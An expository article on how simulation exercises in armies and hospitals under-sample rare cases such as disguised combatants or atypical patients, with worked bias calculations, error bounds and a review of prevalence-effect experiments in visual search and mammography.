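# Sampling bias in military and clinical simulation exercises

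## How exercises select their cases and why rare ones drop out

Military forces and hospitals use simulation exercises to train people and to judge whether a person, a team or a machine is ready for real work. An exercise is a staged set of cases, either live or on a computer. No exercise can include every case that may arise in the field, so its score is an estimate from a sample. The estimate will be off if the sample differs from real work in what it contains or in what proportions, and this error is called sampling bias. Rare cases are the most exposed to it, such as a fighter dressed as a civilian or a patient whose illness looks like a different one.

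The U.S. Army tests its infantry brigades at the Joint Readiness Training Center (JRTC) at Fort Polk, Louisiana. *JRTC*, a U.S. Army news feature about units bound for Iraq and Afghanistan, describes a ribbon-cutting in a mock village where, in the scenario, the Taliban had been active two days earlier. The soldiers stay watchful and the ceremony passes quietly. Any mark they earned there is based on that one ceremony, but it has to represent how they would handle many other meetings with villagers, some of which will not be quiet.

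A clinical exercise can be much smaller. Virtu-ALS is a teaching program in which a student or junior clinician treats an emergency patient in a three-dimensional hospital room, reading the monitor and operating a defibrillator. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) presents a simplified version for computer learners and lists everything an examination in it can reveal. The airway is clear, or it contains vomit, blood or the patient's own tongue. The heart monitor shows one of five rhythms. The list does not include a throat that has swollen shut, so a learner who treats every virtual patient correctly has shown skill only with patients whose findings are on the list.

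Under the U.S. Army regulation *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), which governs JRTC and its sister centres, commanders consider exercise feedback when they assess whether a unit is ready to deploy.

### Terms

A case class is a group of cases that are easy or hard for the same reasons, such as armed fighters in uniform. The test mix is the share of each class in the exercise, and the field mix is the share of each class in real use. Reliability engineers call the field mix the operational profile. Sampling bias is the error in a score caused by a difference between the two mixes. Prevalence is narrower and means the share of cases in which the thing sought, such as a tumour or a weapon, is present. An exercise can get the prevalence right and the mix wrong, for example by including the right proportion of armed men but putting them all in uniform.

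A rare case belongs to a class that seldom occurs but can be named in advance, whereas an unanticipated case belongs to a class that nobody named when designing the exercise, and it may be common. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications at the international date line. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, attributes the failure to computer code that could not handle the change of date. Every aircraft that flies from Hawaii to Japan crosses that line, so the case was routine in the field, but evidently no test had caught it.

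Drift toward training is the tendency of the mix of cases in a test to become more like the cases the system or person trained on. A bound is a stated limit that the true error rate does not exceed, at a given confidence or under given assumptions. Testers want a bound because they seldom know the exact mix of cases in the field.

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) distinguish a neutral sense of "bias", in which a system's performance leans toward some environment or characteristic, from a value-laden sense, in which the system treats some groups of people unfairly. Sampling bias is the neutral kind, but it can also be unfair. For example, if a data set contains no one in a wheelchair, a targeting aid may fail to recognise wheelchair users as people to protect.

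### Role-players and disguised combatants

"Pretend civilian" can mean either a civilian role-player, whom an army hires or assigns to act as a civilian in an exercise, or a disguised combatant, a fighter who pretends to be a civilian. The disguised combatant is the main military example of a rare case. Hired casts at the training centres play more than one side. Breaking Defense (2020) describes mock villages from the Iraq and Afghanistan years in which contractors acted as civilians and as guerrillas. Each contractor counts in the test mix according to the part he plays, so one playing a shopkeeper adds a civilian case, unless the part includes a pistol under his apron, which makes it a disguised combatant case.

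The worst use of the disguise is perfidy, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as inviting an adversary's trust in a protection that the law of war grants or demands, with intent to betray that trust. The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way, and its examples include feigning civilian status. Case Matrix Network, a reference service on international criminal law, cites a 1972 judgment in which Nigeria's Supreme Court held that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations.

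But many disguised combatants are not perfidious. Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* sets out Article 44, under which a fighter who cannot distinguish himself from civilians keeps his combatant status if he carries his arms openly during an engagement and while visibly deploying for an attack. The United States rejects that rule and is not a party to the Protocol. For an exercise designer, the legal dispute matters less than what a sentry can see. A man in farm clothes with a rifle on his shoulder and one with a hidden grenade are both disguised combatants in the loose sense, but the second is much harder to recognise, so they belong in separate case classes.

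### How the test mix drifts toward training

Exercises would miss some rare cases even if they selected cases at random. If disguised combatants make up one encounter in 200, a platoon that has 20 encounters in an exercise has about a 90% chance of meeting none. With 100 encounters, the chance is still about 60%. These chance omissions even out over many exercises, but the effects of design habits don't, because those habits mostly bias selection in the same direction.

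A U.S. Army unit trains toward its mission-essential task list, the tasks it must be able to carry out in war. The regulation has the training centres focus on the same list and assess units against established tasks, conditions and standards. An encounter that the list omits is therefore missing from both the preparation and the assessment, and the results will not show the gap. Sometimes the same person works on both. *Unique, Uncommon, Unrepeatable*, from the U.S. military's media service, DVIDS, describes a sergeant at the National Training Center in California who coached psychological-operations and civil-affairs soldiers and also organised the events in the mock villages for their training.

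Machines are similarly limited by the cases their developers had in mind. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that the data an autonomous system encounters in the field must match the data used to develop and test it, and that war creates many obstacles to collecting such data. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales presentation in which a sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The presenters had vehicles in mind, and the product may well have been good at identifying them.

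Blanchard and Bruun give further examples of such gaps. A threat-recognition tool trained on rural data may be inaccurate in a city, and a system that learned what protected buildings look like from Western churches may not recognise other places of worship. These examples are hypothetical and give no error rates, and the sales video is a single anecdote, so together they make the mechanism plausible but don't show how large its effect is. UNIDIR (2021) also quotes Holland Michel as calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", which seems too strong for some of them, since anybody could have thought to include a tree in the test.

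Training objectives narrow the selection further. The Army regulation describes civilians on the battlefield as roles that present the conditions a unit needs to reach its training objectives, and it lets the centre adjust the capabilities of the opposing force (the soldiers who play the enemy) to those objectives. It names four kinds of role-player. Generic ones are bystanders, shopkeepers and family members; the others bring special skills, a foreign language, or enough knowledge of a country to play its mayors and police chiefs. None of the four is a fighter posing as a shopkeeper, although a separate list of complications includes insurgents and terrorists.

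Exercises like those at JRTC present enemy threats too often but with too little variety. The feature on JRTC describes miles of road where a simulated bomb may go off at any time and an ambush may wait around every bend, which is probably much more action than most real patrols saw. Variety is limited because trainers repeat the threats they have decided to teach. An officer in MilitarySpot says that the centre must incorporate "those scenarios that we expect Soldiers are going to be faced with". This rule is sensible for training, but it necessarily leaves out threats that nobody expects.

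Clinical simulation centres select cases in much the same way. The design standard of the International Nursing Association for Clinical Simulation and Learning calls for centres to find out what learners need, write measurable objectives and then build a case to fit them. A heart attack without chest pain is included if someone has made atypical heart attacks the objective. Otherwise the instructor will want the textbook version, which every learner must be able to handle and examiners can agree on.

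Limited money and time also make rare cases harder to include. Timney (2012), in *Experienced role players improve JRTC training*, reports approximately 1,000 role-players at JRTC in March 2012, in what was then its largest rotation (the Army's word for one unit's turn at the centre). They played Afghan citizens, politicians, interpreters, journalists and Taliban insurgents. This head count comes from an exceptional event and does not show how many role-players played disguised fighters or how often a given platoon encountered one.

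Role-players also varied in quality, from local residents who knew little about Afghan culture to natives of Afghanistan. The planner whom Timney interviewed thought that former members of the Afghan army and police made the most difference, but such people are scarce. JRTC has bought role-players through a support contract, so the type of cast has to be chosen and paid for in advance. Army Technology's *Cubic support training exercises US Army's JRTC* describes the contract as running for an initial year with four option years. A bystander is easy to play, but a convincing disguised combatant requires a good actor, plenty of ordinary villagers to hide among, and time for the trainees to get used to him. Under the regulation, the centre in Germany can host ten rotations a year, and a centre with that schedule cannot spend many days on a character who does nothing suspicious until the last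 day. Safety rules exclude other cases entirely, such as a live-fire test of whether a platoon can pick out one fighter in a crowd of role-players.

Adding a case to a computer simulation costs almost nothing, but the source data can still lack rare cases. Developers often build the simulator or the test set from the same collection they used to train the system. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, part of its guidance on the safety of machine learning, calls for a separate verification set that an independent team can use. Separation stops developers from scoring a system on examples it was trained on, but it does not add missing classes. The guidance allows developers to reuse an existing collection or to gather data in a synthetic environment, and if the collection contains no disguised combatants, neither the training set nor the verification set drawn from it will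 contain any.

Finally, exercises let units repeat tasks. The Army regulation has units retrain tasks that the commander considers essential, and adds that retraining is not a sign of failure. A captain in Timney's article praises the exercise for the chance to make a mistake, learn from it and try again. This is good teaching, but it makes the second attempt less useful as a measurement, because the unit has already seen the situation.

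The same thing happens when engineers retune a machine on the scenarios it failed. If a system passes 34 of 40 scenarios and its engineers adjust it until it also passes five of the six it failed, its score rises from 85 to 97.5 per cent. Some of that gain may carry over to the field and some may apply only to those five scenarios, but the new score does not show how much. Wood describes a cruder temptation in a hypothetical case, where a manufacturer that knows about the date-line fault and fears public punishment for every failed test could keep its aircraft away from the date line.

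Armies have ways to bring rare cases back into exercises. The regulation requires a free-thinking opposing force with an equal chance to win, and an opponent who wants to win will sometimes invent a case that no scenario writer had planned. It also requires the centres to use lessons from current operations. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2005) reports that the Army polled soldiers after their return from overseas about what JRTC should add. Such feedback is probably the best remedy for rare cases that have already happened to someone, but it does less for those that haven't. And as Blanchard and Bruun point out, even an accurate record of past targets over-represents the places that forces watched most closely, so a designer who copies the mix of cases from that record also copies its bias.

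### Sampling bias and confirmation bias in patient simulators

The clearest documented case of a simulator that misjudges rare events comes from intensive care. Liventsev and colleagues examine simulators that predict how a patient will respond to each treatment and reward the outcome, so that a learning program can search for better treatments. Such a simulator can only be as broad as its data. MIMIC-IV, the largest research database they found available, comes from one hospital in Boston. A widely used simulator of type 1 diabetes was validated on 32 people aged 38 ± 12 years, a group that could include few children or old people.

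GYMIC, a simulator of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), draws on an earlier version of the Boston data. It describes the patient's state with 46 numbers and offers 25 drug and fluid treatments. A neural network predicts the next state from those before it. Some treatments occurred only a few times in the records, and every patient who received them did well. In GYMIC these treatments became "silver bullets" that guarantee recovery, but in a real ward they are risky and may do serious harm.

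If a treatment has a true survival rate of 70 per cent and the records contain three patients who received it, there is about a one-in-three chance that all three survived. With several such treatments in the data, one or more will probably look perfect. A learning program that maximises reward will then prescribe them to everyone. A thinly sampled class can therefore do more damage than an absent one, because the program favours the treatments for which the data are most misleading.

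Liventsev and colleagues distinguish sampling bias from what they call confirmation bias, which arises when developers know current clinical practice and build a simulator that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. Virtu-ALS does this by design. If a learner departs from the emergency protocol, the program records a mistake, explains it and does not carry out the action, so the learner never finds out what the action would have done to the patient. Adding cases from the missing classes would correct sampling bias but not confirmation bias, because the program would still mark the protocol as right even for patients for whom it is wrong.

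Liventsev and colleagues consider confirmation bias the more crippling of the two. That is surely correct for simulators used to discover new treatments, but the bias is no defect when the aim is to check whether a junior doctor knows the protocol. They even recommend such simulators as benchmarks for learning algorithms, since the developers know beforehand which strategy a good algorithm should find. One program can also have both biases. GYMIC's reward includes a penalty for severe treatment, meant to steer the learner toward low doses. In effect, the developers used their own prior opinion of good medicine to make up for a gap in the sample. Liventsev and colleagues class the penalty as confirmation bias and accept it as necessary, given the false silver bullets.

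### Low fidelity and test recognition

Low fidelity is one of two other faults that can make an exercise score misleading and that people often confuse with sampling bias. Fidelity is how closely a simulated case resembles the real one. In January 2018, soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division played Afghan troops at JRTC in the U.S. Army's own outgoing camouflage uniform with an Afghan flag on the shoulder, according to Army Times' *First of its kind Army's newest advisers prepare for unit's maiden deployment* (2018). The planners could include as many Afghan troops as they wanted, but an American in an old uniform is a rough copy of an Afghan soldier. A better costume would raise fidelity without changing the mix of cases, and the same is true of much of the spending on realism. StrategyPage mentions a $50 million mock town at Fort Irwin, which was still being planned at the time. A town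 like that makes every encounter in it more lifelike but does not by itself add new kinds of encounter.

The other fault occurs when a performer recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the full emission controls only then, as American regulators made public in 2015. No improvement in the mix of driving conditions on the test bench would have exposed this while the software could still tell the bench from the road. Soldiers always know they are in an exercise, and the builders of mock villages try to make them forget it.

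A tester can distinguish sampling bias, low fidelity and test recognition by looking at the error rate within each case class. If sampling bias is the only fault, the rates are right for the classes in the exercise, but the overall score is wrong because the classes have the wrong weights or one is missing. Low fidelity makes the rates wrong because the performer faced something easier or harder than the real case. Test recognition also makes them wrong, even if every case is a perfect copy. Reweighting the classes to match the field can therefore correct the score only when sampling bias is the only fault, and only for classes the exercise included.

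## How an unrepresentative mix of cases changes a score

To calculate the error that a wrong mix causes in the overall score, let t be each case class's share of the test mix, f its share of the field mix and e the performer's error rate on it. Assume for now that e is the same in the exercise as in the field.

The error rate in the exercise is then Σte, where Σ means adding up over all classes, and the error rate in the field is Σfe. The bias is the difference between them:

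bias = Σte − Σfe = Σ(t − f)e

A negative bias means that the exercise shows too few errors and overrates the performer, and a positive bias means the opposite. A wrong mix distorts the score only when some classes are harder than others. The shares in each mix add up to 1, so the differences t − f add up to zero. If all classes are equally hard, e is the same for every class, and the bias is e times that sum, which is zero.

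In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) shows how the mix can make a score too high or too low, using a made-up image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers both mark every picture correctly, but the one who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs gets an accuracy of 94%, while the one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure for a customer there is 90.7%.

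The effect can be much larger with real systems. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three AI models read the official hazard statements for chemicals from images of a web page. The smallest model made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement and 30 errors in 70 runs on substances with two or more. The team had no usage log, but assumed that 80% of real requests would involve substances with two or more statements, which puts the model's error rate at about 34%. If they had assumed 20%, the same runs would have given an error rate below 9%.

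### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A system at a checkpoint sorts people into combatants and civilians. Most are uniformed combatants or obvious civilians, and a few are hard cases, such as disguised combatants. The last two columns show how many percentage points each class adds to the overall error rate.

| Case class | Field share | Test share | Error rate | Points added in exercise | Points added in field |
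|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain combatants | 70% | 80% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Plain civilians | 28% | 19.8% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Hard cases | 2% | 0.2% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1.28 | 2.06 |

The error rate is 1.28% in the exercise and 2.06% in the field, so the bias is −0.78 percentage points. Hard cases are 2% of field encounters but account for about 39% of field errors.

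Almost all of the bias comes from the shortage of hard cases, which is a small part of the change in mix. Compared with the field, the exercise has replaced 8.2 percentage points of plain civilians and 1.8 points of hard cases with plain combatants. Replacing the civilians lowers the error rate by only 0.08 points, because they are nearly as easy as the combatants. Replacing the hard cases lowers it by 0.70 points. A designer who checked only that the exercise had roughly the right proportions of soldiers and civilians could therefore miss most of the bias.

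Skewing the mix in the opposite direction would make the same system look worse than it is. With 60% plain combatants, 30% plain civilians and 10% hard cases, its error rate in the exercise would be 5.2%, about two and a half times the field rate. An exercise full of ambushes can likewise make a competent platoon look worse than it is.

A biased mix can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a rival system has error rates of 1.5% on plain combatants, 2.5% on plain civilians and 10% on hard cases. Its overall error rate would be higher than the first system's in the original exercise (1.72% against 1.28%) but lower in the field (1.95% against 2.06%). Even a buyer who only wanted a ranking would choose the wrong system.

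These figures are averages over many exercises, and the score from a single exercise also varies by chance. An exercise that draws 500 encounters at random from the test mix includes one hard case on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it includes none. Although the system fails on 40% of hard cases, it has about a 67% chance of completing the exercise without an error on any of them.

### Why an average can hide the class that matters most

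In the exercise, hard cases add only 0.08 percentage points to the error rate. Cutting the error rate on plain combatants from 1% to 0.9% would therefore improve the exercise score as much as eliminating every error on hard cases. In the field, the first change would lower the error rate by 0.07 points and the second by 0.80. Developers who work to raise the exercise score thus have little reason to work on hard cases, which cause the most errors in the field.

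Even a perfectly representative mix doesn't fully solve this problem, because an average weights every error equally, so good results in one group can offset bad results in another. Wiesbrock gives the example of a railway system that must fail to detect no more than one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, but the miss rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit.

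*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in real X-ray systems. One system for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, scored 0.87 overall on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance (the area under the ROC curve). But 80% of the positive cases in the test set already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The system scored 0.94 on those patients and 0.77 on patients without a drain, apparently because it had partly learned to recognise the drain. Patients without a drain are the ones a doctor most needs to find, because their condition can kill them.

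A hip-fracture system in the same study found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643 fractures (6%) but, on these figures, about three in ten of the misses. Because there were so few of them, the 90.0% reflects only about four missed fractures.

Reporting a separate score for each class would expose such gaps, but only if someone has recorded each case's class. In the pneumothorax study, a radiologist had to look through the system's mistakes, notice the missing drains and label the images by hand. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) both warn that the subsets on which imaging systems fail often don't match anything in the patient records. An army that logs each role-player as "civilian" or "combatant" has the same problem because neither label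 separates the man with the hidden grenade from the rest.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Benchmark Islands* that tests of AI agents are least reliable for rare events with serious consequences. Their scheme lets a tester give such events extra weight, but they acknowledge that the result then measures risk rather than average performance in the field. Both numbers are useful, but a report that gives only one should make clear which it is.

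### The largest bias a given mix can cause

The two mixes alone determine the maximum bias. In the example, the exercise has 10 percentage points too many plain combatants, 8.2 too few plain civilians and 1.8 too few hard cases, so the surplus and the shortfall are both 10 points. This is the total variation distance between the mixes, ½Σ|t − f|, which is the share of encounters that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other.

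Moving an encounter from one class to another changes the expected number of errors by at most one, and by a full one only if the performer always fails in one class and never in the other. So the bias cannot exceed the total variation distance. Here the limit is 10 percentage points and the actual bias is 0.78. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools and whose validation tasks may differ from what users ask for. The proof also applies to soldiers and nurses, because it relies only on error rates lying between 0 and 1.

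A tester who knows how far apart the error rates are can lower the ceiling. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) proves a version that multiplies the distance by the gap between the highest and lowest loss, which here is the error rate. In the example, the gap is 39 points, so the ceiling is 3.9 points. If all classes are equally hard, both are zero.

The limit is attractive because it requires no results from the hard class, but even a limit of 3.9 points is large compared with a score of 1.28%. It also requires the field mix, which testers usually have to estimate. Cai and colleagues give a margin of error for estimating the distance from samples. With three classes and 500 recorded encounters each from the exercise and the field, the margin at 95% confidence is about 20 points, twice the distance. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 200,000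 encounters from each. The field mix can also change after the exercise, and that change needs a separate limit.

### When the exercise leaves a class out

If safety rules keep all hard cases out of the exercise, the tester still knows that plain combatants and plain civilians add 0.70 and 0.56 points to the field error rate, a total of 1.26 points. Hard cases make up 2% of field cases, and their error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so they add between 0 and 2 points. The field error rate is therefore between 1.26% and 3.26%, and the exercise results cannot narrow that range.

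This interval is two points wide, which equals the missing class's share of cases in the field. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the general result for data with missing outcomes and traces the argument to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Testing a million more plain encounters would make the 1.26% more precise but leave the interval two points wide. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this an identification problem, one that persists however large the sample, and argues that such problems are often more serious than statistical imprecision.

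Only information or assumptions about the missing class can narrow the interval. If the tester is confident that the system gets no more than half of the hard cases wrong, the upper end falls to 2.26%. A common shortcut is to ignore the missing class and rescale the others to 100%, which gives 1.29%. This assumes that hard cases are as easy as the average plain case. Manski calls extrapolating from an untenable assumption "wishful extrapolation", and the term fits here, since these cases are called hard because they differ from the others.

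The tester also doesn't know what share of field cases belong to classes that nobody anticipated. If the share is 5%, the interval is at least five points wide, but the tester can't tell from the exercise whether the share is 5% or 0.5%.

### How many hard cases a tester needs

Even when an exercise includes hard cases, it may include too few to support any claim about them. A few cases without a failure are weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−ne) when e is small. That chance falls to 5% when ne is about 3, so if a performer gets through n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

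Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3%, and 3% would be high for a routine procedure.

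In the checkpoint example, a tester needs about 300 hard cases without a failure to show that the error rate on such cases is at most 1%. Hard cases make up 0.2% of encounters in the exercise, so collecting that many takes about 150,000 encounters. At the field rate, it still takes about 15,000. A single failure raises the number of hard cases needed to about 470.

Showing that a system handles hard cases badly takes far fewer of them than showing that it handles them reliably. If a system fails on 40% of encounters with disguised combatants, six such encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A designer can stage those six deliberately. If disguised combatants appear in only one in 500 encounters, waiting for six to turn up would take about 3,000 encounters. Adding hard cases deliberately makes the raw average too pessimistic, but the designer can correct this by weighting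 the score for each type of case by how often that type occurs in the field.

The 300 cases must also be independent, so 300 repeats of one ambush don't count as 300 cases. In the chemical study, Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine substances ten times each, so the 20 clean runs on substances with one hazard statement came from only two substances. When they counted substances instead of runs, the upper end of their estimated range for the best model's failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

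### If error rates differ between the exercise and the field

All of these results assume that e is the same in both settings. If it isn't, the bias has a second part. Write e for the error rate in the exercise and e′ for the rate in the field:

bias = Σ(t − f)e + Σf(e − e′)

Correcting the mix of classes removes only the first sum. Suppose half of the hard cases in the field involve a visible rifle and half a hidden weapon, and the system's error rates are 10% and 70% respectively. The error rate for the whole class is still 40%. If the exercise stages only visible rifles, the measured error rate for hard cases is 10% and the overall score is 1.22%. Reweighting the classes to their field shares raises the score to 1.46%, still well below 2.06%.

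The other results fail too. If the test mix matched the field mix, the total variation distance between them would be zero, but the score would still be off by 0.6 points. Three hundred error-free cases with visible rifles would not limit the possible error rate with hidden weapons. The interval for an untested class would also be wrong if the rates for the plain classes were different in the field.

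Here the cause is a class that is too broad, and the solution is to split it. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal throughout each one, though he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically in practice. Cai and colleagues allow for imperfect classes by adding the largest difference in performance within any class to their limit. Here that difference is 60 points, which raises the limit from 10 points to 70 and makes it useless. Splitting works much better. It makes hidden weapons an untested class with a 1% share, so the field error rate must lie between 1.36% and 2.36%.

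Splitting cannot help when the performer's error rate on identical cases differs between the two settings. Low fidelity or the performer recognizing the test can cause this difference. The mix of cases can also cause it, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

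## Experiments that vary how often rare cases appear

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Designers who add rare cases to an exercise to get a large enough sample also make those cases less rare, which may change the error rate the exercise is supposed to measure. To test whether rarity itself causes misses, an experimenter has to vary the prevalence and keep the rest of the task the same.

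### Searches by volunteers

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, a little like an X-rayed bag. The volunteers could look for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They hardly ever reported a tool that wasn't there.

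In a second experiment, common and rare kinds of target appeared in the same session. The volunteers missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of displays, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. They found targets often throughout the session, so boredom can't explain why they missed so many of the rarest kind.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, report a similar pattern among players of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about searching X-rayed bags. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the data cover more than 20 million searches, and half of the bags held something to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection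 rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each doubling of an item's frequency added about the same number of percentage points to its detection rate.

The game is weaker evidence than the laboratory work that rarity causes misses, because its rare items were different objects from its common ones and may have been harder to see. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by hiding the same threats among either 40 bags or 1,000. Volunteers missed about 20% of the threats in the small batch and about 40% in the large one.

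In exercise design, the frequency of each kind of target matters as well as the frequency of targets overall. Soldiers who meet an enemy in every second encounter may still be poor at spotting a kind of enemy that appears once in a thousand encounters.

In all these tasks the image stays on the screen until the viewer decides. A sentry's work is often more like watching a video feed, where a threat can appear and disappear while the sentry isn't paying attention. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes an experiment, supported by the Army Research Laboratory, in which 108 people watched simulated surveillance footage from several cameras. They missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and did better when threats were more frequent.

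### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs among experts doing their real job. They used 100 mammograms, 50 showing a cancer and 50 from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years. Over nine months, they added these under invented names to the ordinary screening work of 14 breast radiologists at a large teaching hospital. About 0.3% of the women screened there had cancer, and the additions raised the share only to about 1%. Each test case went to one radiologist, and none of the 14 reported recognising an inserted case.

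Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, which took about three hours. They knew it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers there, whereas the group had missed 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic readings had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. They raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory, compared with 20% in the clinic, but chance could explain that difference.

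The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Fifteen misses in 50 cases are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Some of the 50 cancers were on old mammograms that another reader had passed as normal, with the tumour visible only in hindsight, so the 30% miss rate isn't an estimate of the share of cancers the hospital misses overall.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an experiment varying only prevalence is impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a realistic prevalence in the laboratory would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms. Evans and colleagues also doubt that motivation explains the gap, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

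Radiologists call a difference between performance in the clinic and in a reading study the laboratory effect. David Gur and colleagues introduced the term in 2008, after finding that nine radiologists did better on average in the clinic than when they read mammograms in a laboratory. Their comparison counted false alarms as well as misses. The finding suggests that staged tests, including laboratory readings, do not always make people look better than they are, which makes prevalence a more plausible explanation for the result of Evans and colleagues.

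### Why people miss rare targets

Kunar, Rich and Wolfe list three possible causes: people demand more evidence before they report a target, they stop searching too early, or they give the wrong response out of habit.

Psychologists call the first of these a criterion shift. Every image leaves the viewer with a stronger or weaker impression that a target is there, and the viewer reports one when that impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Raising the criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms, even though the viewer sees as well as before. This may explain why an earlier laboratory experiment by Gur's group found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. The experiment measured the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't change if readers merely become less willing to report a disease. As Evans and colleagues note, a later reanalysis did find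 that the readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence.

A criterion shift alone fits the mammography results only roughly. In the textbook model, the impressions from healthy and cancerous images form two bell curves of equal width. If the radiologists had gone from 12% to 30% misses only by raising their criterion, their false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites research in which a model with curves of unequal width suits such tasks better, but that model predicts even fewer false alarms, below 5%. With only 50 healthy cases, the discrepancy may be due to chance. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, or something else about the setting may have made them less accurate.

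Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner initially proposed that people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early. As people correctly answer "no" again and again, they get faster, until they give up in less time than it usually takes to find a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, also blamed speed but suspected that people often saw the target and pressed the wrong key.

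Twenty people looked for tools among up to 18 objects. Each person did 200 searches at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Half of the group could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of tools missed | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction possible | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction possible, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction possible, final answers | 4% | 10% | 10% |

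Nobody told participants when they had made a mistake, but those who could correct their answers fixed most of their misses on rare tools. False alarms stayed below 1% throughout. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence may not be a general cause of missed targets. That conclusion is too strong, because the final miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as the tools became rarer, and a study of ten people is too small to dismiss that rise as chance.

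Later experiments also count against wrong key presses as the main cause. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained screeners miss rare threats too, and they note that in harder searches the effect persists even when people can correct their answers. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier (2010) quotes the abstract of a baggage experiment that raised the prevalence to 98%. Participants raised more false alarms, as a lower criterion would predict. They did not rush their "yes" responses, as would be expected if fast, habitual answers were the cause.

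Early stopping can't be the whole explanation either, because making people search for longer hardly helps. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review experiments that forced viewers to wait before answering, showed them the display in two halves, or used an eye tracker to point out the parts they hadn't looked at. None of these methods removed the effect. The most likely explanation is that the criterion and the stopping time both change, and that mistaken key presses add to the misses in fast, easy tasks. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, according to Fleck and Mitroff, so hasty key presses probably matter much less for them than for students who answer in under three seconds.

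### What this does to an exercise score

The bias formula in the previous section has a term for the difference in error rates between the exercise and the field. Because of the prevalence effect, that term depends on the mix of cases in the exercise, so a designer who changes the mix to measure performance on rare cases better also changes the error rates being measured.

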